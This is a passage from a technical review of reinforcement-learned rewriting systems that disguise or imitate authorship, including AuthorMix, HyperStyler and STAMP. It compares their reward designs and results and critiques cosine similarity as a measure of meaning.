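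Liu and colleagues had decided against MIS because it was trained on very short texts and their Reddit posts were longer. It suits AuthorMix better, since AuthorMix mostly rewrites single sentences, but it still makes mistakes. In one sentence from a novel, the speaker says they want to tell everyone something. A rewrite by TinyStyler, a smaller style-transfer model, contains "and tell you all" four times, and MIS gives it 0.800. GPT-5.1's fluent but embellished rewrite gets 0.768. Repeating a statement doesn't change what it implies, so an entailment score, like a cosine, needs a separate check for repetition.

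### Mixing authors with 128 numbers

AuthorMix also restricts what the reward can change. Thillainathan and colleagues first trained ten adapters, each for a single author, such as Jane Austen, Mark Twain or P. G. Wodehouse. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen language model behaves, in this case LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each adapter was trained to turn neutral paraphrases of its author's sentences back into the originals.

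To imitate a new author, the program does the following:

1. It uses STAR to find the four adapters whose authors write most like the target, based on 16 sentences by the target.
2. It gives each adapter a separate mixing weight in each of the model's 32 layers, which makes 128 numbers, all starting at zero.
3. GRPO uses the reward to adjust those 128 numbers and nothing else.

A positive weight adds an adapter's effect in that layer, and a negative weight subtracts it. With all the weights at zero, the model is the original LLaMA, which already paraphrases well. Training takes about 40 minutes on one graphics card and uses no KL penalty.

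### Scoring with models that the training never used

A model can learn the quirks of whatever scores it, so a fair test needs held-out scorers. *TinyStyler* (2024) describes a test that uses one embedding model to choose among candidate rewrites and LUAR to evaluate the result. Thillainathan and colleagues replaced both their style scorer and their meaning scorer. They trained a new style embedding model, CAV, on novels, with examples chosen to make topic a poor clue to authorship, and used SBERT similarity to measure meaning.

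The table covers 100 pairs of source and target authors. "Joint" is the geometric mean of the style and meaning scores, calculated for each pair and then averaged.

| Method | Toward (STAR) | MIS | Joint | Toward (CAV) | SBERT | Joint, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA without adapters | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
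| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| STYLL | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| ASTRAPOP-DPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

AuthorMix has the best joint score on both sets of measures, 0.34 and 0.50. It improved on LLaMA without adapters in all four component scores, including the two not used in its training. This is good evidence that it learned more than how to score well on STAR and MIS.

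Almost everything scores higher under CAV, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.50 doesn't mean that AuthorMix did better on the held-out measures. Even the neutral paraphrase, which imitates nobody, has a toward score of 0.21 under CAV and nearly the same joint score as TinyStyler. Part of the movement toward the target that CAV measures may just be the loss of the source author's style.

The two style models also rank the other systems differently. STYLL has the lowest joint score of the style-transfer methods on the training measures but shares second place on the held-out ones. Thillainathan and colleagues write that the order of the methods is preserved, but only AuthorMix's lead is. That lead is small on the training measures, where a later version of TinyStyler that filters several candidates for similarity scored 0.33. When the researchers rebuilt AuthorMix on another language model, Qwen2.5-7B,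 it tied with the ordinary TinyStyler at 0.31 on the training measures but kept its lead on the held-out ones.

### The same reward on a less restricted model

Thillainathan and colleagues also retrained ASTRAPOP with GRPO on AuthorMix's reward. This time, training could change all the weights of an adapter shared by every author. The entailment score was 0.63 before this training, 0.55 after 300 steps and 0.62 after 3,000, compared with AuthorMix's 0.83. Putting MIS in the reward did not raise the entailment score. After 300 steps, the toward score had risen from 0.16 to 0.18 when measured with STAR but stayed at 0.26 when measured with CAV, so the small gain in style may have been specific to the scorer.

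AuthorMix attributes its advantage to mixing adapters rather than to the optimizer, but the comparison leaves other explanations open. ASTRAPOP started with a much lower entailment score than LLaMA's 0.81, and its input is a neutral paraphrase instead of the original text. The paper doesn't include a fairer test, which would start from the same LLaMA model, give it the original text and use GRPO to update a whole adapter.

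A small experiment gives better evidence that the restriction protects meaning. Thillainathan and colleagues trained the mixing weights for two target authors on one half of the reward at a time.

| Reward | Toward (STAR) | MIS | Toward (CAV) | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward score only | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Entailment score only | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

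AuthorMix's entailment score was still 0.80 when it was trained with no meaning reward and no KL penalty. By contrast, TAROT's PPO model, trained on its authorship reward alone, shrank its output to a few words. The tasks differ, but GRPO evidently did less damage to the text because it adjusted only 128 mixing weights over 300 steps.

Two results in this table are odd. The model trained only on the toward score did worse on that score than the model trained on both scores. Thillainathan and colleagues suggest that it ended up producing degenerate rewrites, but that seems inconsistent with its entailment score of 0.80, and CAV showed no difference between the two models. The model trained only on entailment nearly copied its input, as expected, but its entailment score was lower than that of the model trained on both. With two target authors and one training run each, these results may be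 due to chance.

Training only a few numbers doesn't guarantee a usable model. When Thillainathan and colleagues required the weights in each layer to be positive and add up to one, 94 of the 100 author pairs collapsed, with an average entailment score of 0.23. They conclude that the model needs negative weights to suppress adapters. But nearly all the weight can go to one adapter even when weights must be positive, and a single adapter on its own had an entailment score of 0.86 and a joint score of 0.17. GRPO therefore failed to find acceptable settings that were available.

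Another search method, which tries out weights without gradients, collapsed on Qwen to nearly empty outputs, with entailment scores close to zero and an away score of about 1.0. These outputs would have scored almost perfectly under a reward for distance alone.

### Where AuthorMix fails

The published failures show what each half of the reward overlooks:

- A verse by Lewis Carroll came back almost unchanged, with an entailment score of 0.95 and a toward score of 0.
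- A long sentence about Dr. Johnson's dictionary lost most of its quotation. The entailment score of 0.12 exposed this.
- AuthorMix translated Charlotte Brontë's "berceau" as "cradle", and the entailment score dropped to 0.03. Thillainathan and colleagues count this among the failures that MIS catches. The French word can also mean a garden arbor, which fits Brontë's sentence better.
- One input occasionally produced no output at all.

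Some of the successful rewrites are also awkward. For the sentence about telling everyone something, AuthorMix wrote two announcements in a row, one "declared" and the other "exclaimed". It scored 0.905 for entailment, the highest of the methods compared. When the target was F. Scott Fitzgerald, whose example sentences include "she exclaimed triumphantly", other rewrites gained "declared firmly" and "said bluntly". Such phrasing does appear often in the examples, but a reader might take the rewrites for parody.

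### HyperStyler and newer comparisons

*HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, September 2026) compared a wider range of methods, but not AuthorMix. Its system gives more weight to the target author's sentences that best suit the text it is rewriting, whereas TinyStyler averages them all. The model writes many rewrites, a program keeps the ones that score well for style and meaning, and the model trains on those without policy optimisation.

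Shin and colleagues measured style with LUAR, which they did not use in training HyperStyler. The table gives joint scores, which combine toward, away and a version of MIS adjusted for the score that unrelated posts would get. In the "best of five" rows, the system writes five candidates and a program picks one.

| Method | Reddit | Blogs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.273 |
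| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.390 | 0.407 | 0.281 |
| TinyStyler | 0.399 | 0.434 | 0.278 |
| TinyStyler, best of five | 0.436 | 0.452 | 0.294 |
| HyperStyler | 0.418 | 0.489 | 0.370 |
| HyperStyler, best of five | 0.485 | 0.538 | 0.372 |

On Reddit, picking the best of five outputs raised HyperStyler's meaning score from 0.578 to 0.791 and barely changed its toward score. This large gain required no extra training, but MIS appears to be used both to help select the output and to score its meaning, so only the style score is a held-out measure here. The toward scores are still low, at 0.15 on Reddit. They aren't comparable with AuthorMix's because Shin and colleagues use a formula based on cosines instead of angles.

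They also retrained ASTRAPOP on T5-large, which is about a ninth the size of the original LLaMA model. On blogs, this version had a toward score of 0.255, the highest in the comparison, but a meaning score of only 0.014. It imitated the target's style but lost nearly all of the source's content. With the original LLaMA, the toward score was about the same (0.244) and the meaning score was 0.569. The exact figures may be unreliable, since another ASTRAPOP row for blogs is almost identical to one for news, which could be a copying error. But a variant with its inputs in a different order failed in the same way on blogs, with a meaning score of 0.077.

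HyperStyler's failures point to a conflict within the task. How much a person says is part of their style, so a perfect imitation would sometimes have to change the content. The system drops details from a long source when the target author writes short reactions, and it pads a short source when the target author writes at length. For example, it added the opinion that "AJ Green is a good player" to a one-line complaint about early-season rankings.

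### Can readers judge the style?

Thillainathan and colleagues had people judge 250 rewrites, 50 from each of five systems, with three raters per rewrite. To judge style, the raters saw five sentences by the source author and five by the target author and chose which set the rewrite resembled more.

| System | Meaning (0–2) | Target style chosen | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 1.51 | 40% | 77% |
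| STYLL | 1.27 | 63% | 87% |
| TinyStyler | 1.13 | 61% | 49% |
| ASTRAPOP-DPO | 0.99 | 57% | 79% |
| AuthorMix | 1.61 | 63% | 89% |

AuthorMix came first or tied for first on every question. The ratings of meaning correlated with the entailment score at 0.47, which supports using that score in a reward. The ratings of style correlated with the STAR toward score at only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

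STAR may measure something other than what people recognize as style. An embedding model can tell authors apart by any regularity in their writing, including some that no reader would notice. If so, training on the toward score may produce rewrites that software attributes to the chosen author but people don't. This might not matter to someone trying to avoid identification by software, but it would matter to someone who wants a convincing imitation.

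The other interpretation is that untrained raters can't judge the style of a single sentence. Two raters gave the same answer only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.11 for style and 0.32 for meaning. Shin and colleagues tried to find better raters by admitting only people who matched three texts to the right authors, but alpha was still 0.10. However, the test was not very selective, because one in eight people would pass by guessing.

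Noisy ratings limit the correlation any measure can reach. By a standard correction, even a perfect measure of style would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three raters who agree this little. A correlation of 0.10 is well below that limit, so the raters' inconsistency probably isn't the whole explanation. But STAR is also unreliable on short texts. In a test with 50 novelists, it identified the right author for only 24.5% of passages, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Two measures this noisy could both track style and still hardly correlate. Ratings of longer passages by people who know the target authors' work well would help to decide between the two readings.

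## STAMP: more pressure on texts that stand out

Keep It Private and TAROT apply the same reward to every text, however distinctive its style. Researchers at Santa Clara University and eBay argue that this distorts ordinary texts more than necessary and protects unusual ones too little, since attribution programs are more accurate on texts that resemble few others in style. Their first system to address this, from 2025, scores the style of unusual texts differently. Their second, STAMP, also gives privacy more weight when a text stands out.

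### A tree of earlier rewrites

In *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first built a style embedding by training a small network on top of an existing style model to tell bloggers apart, using author labels. A text counts as an outlier if its average cosine distance from a reference collection is more than two standard deviations above the mean. They prompt the rewriting model to use a neutral, formal tone for outliers.

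The system stores its accepted rewrites in a minimum spanning tree, which links a set of points without loops and with the smallest possible total link length. Each point is a style embedding, and the length of a link is the cosine distance between two embeddings. For each new rewrite, the system finds the nearest stored neighbor. If the distance between them is larger than the minimum distance recorded for that neighbor, the rewrite becomes a new branch. Otherwise, the system merges it into the neighbor and adds one to the neighbor's count. Common styles therefore build up high counts, and rare styles get their own branches.

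The style reward compares a rewrite with this store:

outlier: average similarity + similarity to the nearest stored texts − penalties

other texts: 1 − average similarity − penalties

The penalties are meant to keep the outputs varied in style and wording. A rewrite with an average similarity of 0.6, a local similarity of 0.8 and penalties of 0.3 scores 1.1 under the outlier rule and 0.1 under the other. Making it more similar to the rest of the texts raises its score under the outlier rule and lowers the other score. Neither formula uses the links between points, so the tree's only role is to determine which rewrites the program stores.

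The full reward is a weighted sum of this score, BERTScore, a length score, a penalty for keeping names from the original, and a check on the output format. The weights are the same for every text. STAMP uses GRPO to train an adapter on a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters.

On reviews by 10 Yelp users, an attacker had an F1 score of 0.505 on STAMP's rewrites, compared with 0.664 for the best of three other methods. On IMDb the scores were 0.489 and 0.670. Sentiment classification worked about as well on STAMP's rewrites as on the best competitor's. When components were added one at a time on Yelp, the attacker's score fell from 0.745 to 0.622 with reinforcement learning, to 0.608 with extra context in the prompt, to 0.549 with the stored styles, and to 0.505 when the model was asked to reason before rewriting. Adding the reasoning step left the other three reported scores identical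 to four decimal places, which would be surprising for a separately trained model.

The evidence on diversity is unclear. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the outputs share, so a lower score should mean more variety, but a higher score counts as better in the results table. The table may report an inverted version of Self-BLEU, since the method with the lowest score also has the poorest vocabulary on all three datasets.

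A published sample shows the kind of changes the reward allows. A Yelp reviewer calls a bar "one of the most neighborhood of all neighborhood bars" and recommends it to people who miss their "nasty days" at a rougher one. In the rewrite, the bar is "one of the most discreetly located establishments" and suits people who "yearn for a refined and sanitary atmosphere". The rewrite loses the slang and the joke about missing the rougher bar, and its tone is stilted and promotional.

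### How STAMP measures distinctiveness

STAMP replaces the tree with a set of prototypes, points in the style space that each stand for a cluster of similar styles. The program computes the average cosine distance, d, from a text to all the prototypes. If d is well above the average distance between prototypes, the text is an outlier. The program also converts d into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the risk score sets the weight on privacy:

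w = (d − lowest d) ÷ (highest d − lowest d)

privacy weight = w₀ + α × w

With a range from 0.30 to 0.70, a text at 0.34 has a risk score of 0.1 and a text at 0.66 has 0.9. If w₀ is 0.4 and α is 1, their privacy weights are 0.5 and 1.3. (These are invented values, since Shi and colleagues don't publish theirs.)

Distance from the prototypes is a rough guide to risk. Every prototype counts equally, no matter how many texts it represents, so a style that thousands of people share could look isolated if only one prototype represents it and the others are far away. An unusual text may also be unlike its author's other writing, which would make it harder to attribute.

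STAMP also assigns each text a target prototype. For an outlier, it picks one from a crowded region, much as Li and colleagues use prompts to pull student posts towards the typical style of their cluster. For an ordinary text, it picks a nearby but different style during training, and the prototype farthest from the text's own style after training. The choice after training seems at odds with the aim of disturbing ordinary texts less.

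### A larger model supplies the first examples

Shi and colleagues found it unstable to apply reinforcement learning directly to a small model, so they first created example rewrites. A larger language model, the teacher, receives each text with its target prototype and writes several candidates. The program discards those with a low BERTScore and keeps the one with the highest value of

distance from the original's style − γ × distance from the target prototype

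where γ is a constant. Llama-3.2-3B learns to reproduce these rewrites, and GRPO continues from there. STAMP therefore does train on example rewrites, though no person wrote them. The small model can later run on a user's own computer without sending private text to the teacher.

### The four reward terms

The reward is

privacy weight × (uncertainty + style − retained names) + utility weight × meaning

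**Uncertainty.** A classifier assigns the rewrite a probability for each of n candidate authors. The reward is the entropy of those probabilities divided by log n:

uncertainty = −Σ p log p ÷ log n

The score is 1 when the classifier finds all the authors equally likely and 0 when it is certain of one. With 10 authors, a classifier that gives one of them 90% and splits the rest equally produces a score of 0.24, whether or not that author is the right one. A rewrite that makes the classifier confidently name the wrong author therefore scores low.

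*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) offers some evidence for this choice. It used GRPO to train a model to hide personal attributes such as age and income. When the reward penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker used in training. A stronger attacker got 43.0% of the attributes right on a hard test set, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalized any confident guess. But the first model also scored higher on preserving the text's usefulness (0.835 against 0.773), so milder rewriting may explain some of the difference.

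An attack can succeed even when uncertainty is high. If the right author has a probability of 19% and nine others have 9% each, the uncertainty score is 0.98, but an attacker who picks the most likely author is still right.

The style term is the cosine distance between the style embeddings of the original and the rewrite. For outliers, the program subtracts the distance between the rewrite and the target prototype, which rewards moving toward the prototype as well as away from the original.

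The **retained names** penalty is the share of the original's names that also appear in the rewrite. A named-entity recognition program finds the names of people, places, organizations and similar items in both texts.

**Meaning.** BERTScore counts only above a floor of 0.80:

meaning = (BERTScore − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, or 0 if this is negative

Raw BERTScores occupy a narrow range, and the formula stretches it. A score of 0.96 becomes 0.8, and 0.88 becomes 0.4. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar rescaling to make the scores easier to read. It sets zero at the average score of a million pairs of random sentences, computed separately for each language and model.

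Shi and colleagues don't say which model they use for BERTScore. PyPI's *BERTScore* page gives an example in which the default English model's raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies that unrelated text gets a raw score of about 0.83 on average. If STAMP uses that model, a floor of 0.80 is too low to exclude unrelated text, which would earn about 0.16 on average.

### An ordinary and an unusual text

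The example below uses the privacy weights of 0.5 and 1.3 from above and a utility weight of 2. The scores are invented. Each original contains two names. The light edit and the heavy rewrite each keep one name, and the unrelated text keeps neither.

| | Light edit | Heavy rewrite | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Distance from original style | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
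| Retained names | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Meaning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total for an ordinary original | **1.55** | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Distance from target (outlier only) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total for an outlying original | 0.69 | 1.19 | **1.30** |

For the ordinary text, the light edit scores highest because the heavy rewrite loses more in meaning than it gains in privacy. For the outlier, the heavy rewrite scores 0.50 higher than the light edit, as intended, but the unrelated text now scores higher than both.

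Different weights could prevent this, and the teacher's examples start the model far from such outputs. Still, a rewrite that falls below the 0.80 floor loses only the meaning reward and keeps the privacy reward, so losing more meaning doesn't lower its reward further. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh use a stricter rule, giving any rewrite below their usefulness threshold a total reward of −1, whatever its privacy score.

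GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a higher privacy weight changes which rewrite of an outlier gets the highest reward, but it doesn't make the model learn more from outliers than from other texts.

### Which parts need author labels

STAMP's uncertainty term requires a list of candidate authors and training texts labelled with their names, because it uses a classifier trained on their writing. TAROT requires neither. The prototypes, the risk scores and BERTScore don't need such labels either, although the underlying style embedding may. In the 2025 system, that embedding was trained on labelled blogs.

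This makes STAMP better suited to an organization releasing texts by known authors than to someone outside the author list who wants to disguise a post. The classifier can still score that person's rewrite, but the score measures only how hard the rewrite is to match to the listed authors.

### Results on Yelp, Twitter and IMDb

The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. The attacker's score should be low and the sentiment score high. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that removes identifying details, and DP-MLM replaces words partly at random to provide differential privacy.

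| Method | Yelp, attacker | Yelp, sentiment | Twitter, attacker | Twitter, sentiment | IMDb, attacker | IMDb, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.912 |
| Presidio | 0.804 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.834 |
| StyleMix | 0.584 | 0.779 | 0.497 | 0.813 | 0.603 | 0.802 |
| DIPPER | 0.674 | 0.723 | 0.527 | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.761 |
| DP-MLM | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.603 | 0.750 | 0.470 | 0.758 |
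| TAROT-PPO | 0.515 | 0.805 | 0.641 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.775 |
| TAROT-DPO | 0.307 | 0.772 | 0.550 | 0.764 | 0.347 | 0.571 |
| STAMP | 0.292 | 0.809 | 0.311 | 0.814 | 0.352 | 0.819 |

STAMP has the lowest attacker score on Yelp and Twitter and nearly ties with TAROT-DPO on IMDb. Shi and colleagues say that it also leads on utility. It does among the methods that change the writing itself, but Presidio has a higher sentiment score on all three datasets.

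The attacker's scores on Twitter evidently measure how well it guesses the writer's gender, since three of the baseline scores match the gender scores in the 2025 paper. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 0.33. The attacker scores slightly lower than that against STAMP, at 0.311.

The comparison with TAROT on IMDb is unreliable. Three of its four figures, 0.889, 0.347 and 0.571, match the accuracies that Loiseau and colleagues published for their own test, but STAMP's table is headed macro-F1. That would explain why TAROT-PPO appears to make reviews easier to attribute than the originals. Accuracy on the original reviews was also different in TAROT's own test, at 99.8% for attribution and 73.5% for sentiment.

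Comparing each system with its own starting point is fairer. TAROT-DPO kept 78% of the original sentiment accuracy, and STAMP kept 90% of the original sentiment score. The attacker kept 35% of its accuracy against TAROT-DPO and 41% of its score against STAMP. By this rough measure, TAROT-DPO hides authors slightly better and STAMP still preserves sentiment better, though STAMP's lead is smaller than the gap between 0.571 and 0.819.

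Most scores for the other baselines are the same as in the 2025 paper, but three attacker scores are lower by almost exactly 0.1 or 0.2. These may be typing errors, which would make the competing methods look better than they were.

STAMP also improves on the 2025 system, lowering attacker scores from 0.505 to 0.292 on Yelp and from 0.489 to 0.352 on IMDb. But it added the teacher, the uncertainty reward and the variable weight all at once. Shi and colleagues don't report results for a version with a fixed privacy weight, or separate results for outliers and ordinary texts, so it's unclear whether putting more pressure on texts that stand out caused the improvement.

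### Removing names while keeping the meaning

The penalty for retained names conflicts with the meaning reward. A restaurant review is of little use without the restaurant's name, but the penalty treats that name like the reviewer's own. The privacy weight also multiplies this penalty, so an unusual writing style increases the pressure to delete names, even if they reveal nothing about the author. In the worked example, deleting the remaining name raises the reward by the same amount as a BERTScore gain of 0.025 for the ordinary text and 0.065 for the outlier.

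An invented name avoids the penalty as well as a general description does, because the penalty checks only whether the old name is gone. In the 2025 system's bar review, "Old Metairie" became "the Oakwood district", which the reviewer never mentioned. The prompt had included an instruction to use fake values. Another sample replaced Brooklyn with "a northeastern city", which is vague but true. *Keep it Simple*, by contrast, rejected any rewrite that introduced a new name.

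Sentiment scores would reveal little of this damage, since a complaint about the wrong restaurant is still a complaint. Rating meaning separately can reveal it. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh ran their model at its most private setting, a language model judge rated the rewrites 0.98 for readability but only 0.42 for preserving meaning.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stylistic isolation is only a proxy for privacy risk and that STAMP relies on a non-adaptive attacker. On their conference poster, however, they describe a test against an attacker that trains on some of the rewrites, and they report that STAMP's protection weakened less than that of other methods. The non-adaptive attacker may be the classifier inside the reward, which stays the same if training never updates it. In 2025, the group planned to have people judge the rewrites, but the STAMP results include no human ratings.

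## Does cosine similarity measure meaning?

Keep It Private and TAROT both treat a high cosine similarity between original and rewrite as evidence that the meaning has survived, but some of their rewrites reversed the meaning. Commercial software built around language models often makes the same assumption, using a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, whether one document duplicates another, or whether an answer is correct. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested several such checks and concluded that the score tracks wording far more closely than meaning.

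### Why a reversal looks like a close match

Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while restating it faithfully in new words changes nearly all of them. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" share three of five words, an overlap of 0.6. "Do not give participants the medication" means the same as the first sentence but shares only "the" with it, an overlap of 0.11. In Frias's material, natural reversals averaged an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06.

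A sentence that reverses the original's meaning usually shares more words with it than a restatement does, so a score that measured only shared words would rank reversals above restatements. If researchers collect test pairs without controlling for this overlap, they can't tell whether a bad result means that the embedding ignores meaning or only that it also responds to wording.

Frias separated the two with a 2 × 2 design. Each original sentence gets four variants, as in this invented example for "Withhold the study drug if chest pain occurs":

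| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the trial drug if chest pain occurs | Patients whose chest hurts should not get the medicine |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug if chest pain occurs | Patients whose chest hurts should still get the medicine |

Ten originals for each of two tasks gave 80 pairs, which Frias ran through nine configurations of seven embedding models. Frias reported the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen faithful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Ten of each give 100 comparisons, and if the faithful variant scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that always gets the order backwards gives 0.

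When Frias imitated a naive test set by comparing close reversals with distant restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the others. With wording held equal, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The two best models separated close reversals from close paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. So embeddings can reflect a reversal, and the naive test greatly understates how well they do. But all nine configurations were far better at separating close wording from distant wording, with an AUROC of 0.975 or above.

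The cosine threshold that best separated same from opposite decisions also shifted by a median of 0.26 between close and distant wording, so no single threshold works well for both.

### A check that approved everything

Frias also audited a check from a working system. The check flags a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest cosine was 0.83, and the rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

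The low threshold was part of the problem, since the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. But a better threshold would hardly have helped, because even when using the test answers to choose one, Frias found none that gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of change on two sets of texts, the second written in a separate session without access to the first.

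| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every rewrite that weakened an obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. These sets don't control for how much wording each rewrite changes, so the low figures partly reflect how little text a rewrite has to replace to weaken an obligation. The check also used a poor embedding model, which scored close to chance in the balanced test too.

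The audit is small, with only ten pairs per cell, so the 95% interval for the best AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator supplied the labels, and one author ran the project, using one language model to generate short software and clinical instructions. Frias claims the results only for these texts and this one system, so tests by other people with other designs are important.

### Negation, swapped roles and numbers

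*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one rule-based change to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". It keeps the pair only if an entailment model predicts with more than 90% confidence that the two sentences contradict each other. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

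An embedding model fails an item if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it places a true paraphrase. The table shows how often the 29 tested models failed on each edit.

| Edit | Failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0 |
| Negation | 29.2 |
| Swapped roles | 20.8 |
| Deleted detail | 10.3 |
| Broader term | 8.7 |

The last two figures are probably too reassuring. "An animal bites the tiger" is vaguer than the original but doesn't contradict it, so the filter would have removed it. The test therefore provides little evidence about ordinary loss of detail, which is common in the rewrites from Keep It Private and TAROT.

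The true paraphrases came from two collections, and comparing them supports Frias's argument on a much larger scale. Paraphrases in the first collection shared most of their words with the originals, while those in the second, which ChatGPT wrote, shared far fewer. On a measure that combines accuracy with AUROC, a GTE model scored 0.91 on the first collection and 0.69 on the second, and LaBSE fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Embeddings distinguish reversals from faithful paraphrases well when the paraphrases stay close to the original wording. A rewrite that hides its author is meant to move away from that wording, so it is more like the ChatGPT paraphrases.

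In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) compared edits of the same size by inserting one word into a sentence, either "not" or a meaningless extra article. On short Dutch phrases, one Dutch model separated the two kinds of edit almost completely. FastText, an older method, placed the negated versions closer to the original than the versions with an extra article. Results like these depend heavily on the model, so evidence about one model doesn't carry over to another.

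*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether gte-large-en-v1.5, the model that supplies TAROT's meaning reward, scores a paraphrase higher than a negation. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the model gave a cosine of 0.86 to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated as nearly equivalent, and 0.95 to a negated version of the headline. Over the whole test, it scored the paraphrase higher 75% of the time.

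Numbers may be even harder for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models could match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers that differ only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. This task requires comparing sizes, though, and a model that fails at it could still detect that a number has changed, which is all a meaning reward needs.

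### Can the embedding be repaired?

Cao's remedy is a small adapter that leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives each dimension of its output a weight. A cosine is a sum of contributions from the separate dimensions. For each dimension k, Cao calculates how much more it contributes to the similarity with a paraphrase than to the similarity with a negation, and averages this over the training examples to get v. The weight is then

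weight of k = exp(a × v of k) ÷ Σ exp(a × v of each dimension)

A larger value of a emphasizes the dimensions that respond to negation more strongly. The next table gives accuracy in percent. In the simple test, a model chooses between a paraphrase and a negation. The harder test has three candidates, so guessing gives 33%. These candidates mix negations with antonyms, and a model has to recognize, for example, that "not dangerous" is a paraphrase of "safe".

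| Model | Simple test | With adapter | Harder test | Adapter from simple test | Adapter from 200 harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-large | 75 | 80 | 54 | 56 | 66 |
| bge-large | 80 | 87 | 65 | 69 | 80 |
| mxbai-large | 84 | 89 | 66 | 69 | 81 |
| all-mpnet-base | 71 | 74 | 31 | 34 | 45 |

The adapter lowers the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. It helps most on the kind of negation it was trained on. Weights learned on the simple test add only two to four points on the harder one, while training on 200 examples of the harder kind adds 12 to 15. Frias fitted a rule that combines cosine with word overlap to the pairs from the 2 × 2 design, but this was also unreliable on new texts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the first set of altered instructions and only 0.53 on the second.

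Reweighting helps, which suggests that the embeddings contain information about negation that plain cosine underuses. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found similar evidence in models that link text with images, where adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. A shift this large can still look negligible on the cosine scale, because two vectors of length 1 that differ by 0.31 have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

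Retraining the embedding model is a more drastic option. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) added altered sentences as negative examples. The retrained models gave lower similarities to negated sentences but still handled swapped roles poorly. They also became worse at finding relevant documents, by 8% to 9% for three models and 40% for a fourth. A training reward doesn't search for documents, so this loss matters less here than the remaining problem with swapped roles.

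Ralev and colleagues had more success with a separate small network that takes the full matrix of token similarities between two texts as input. A simpler rule, which matches each token with its most similar counterpart, still gave altered sentences nearly perfect scores. BERTScore, the meaning measure in STAMP, matches tokens in much the same way and may well share this weakness.

### What a rewriter gains by keeping a "not"

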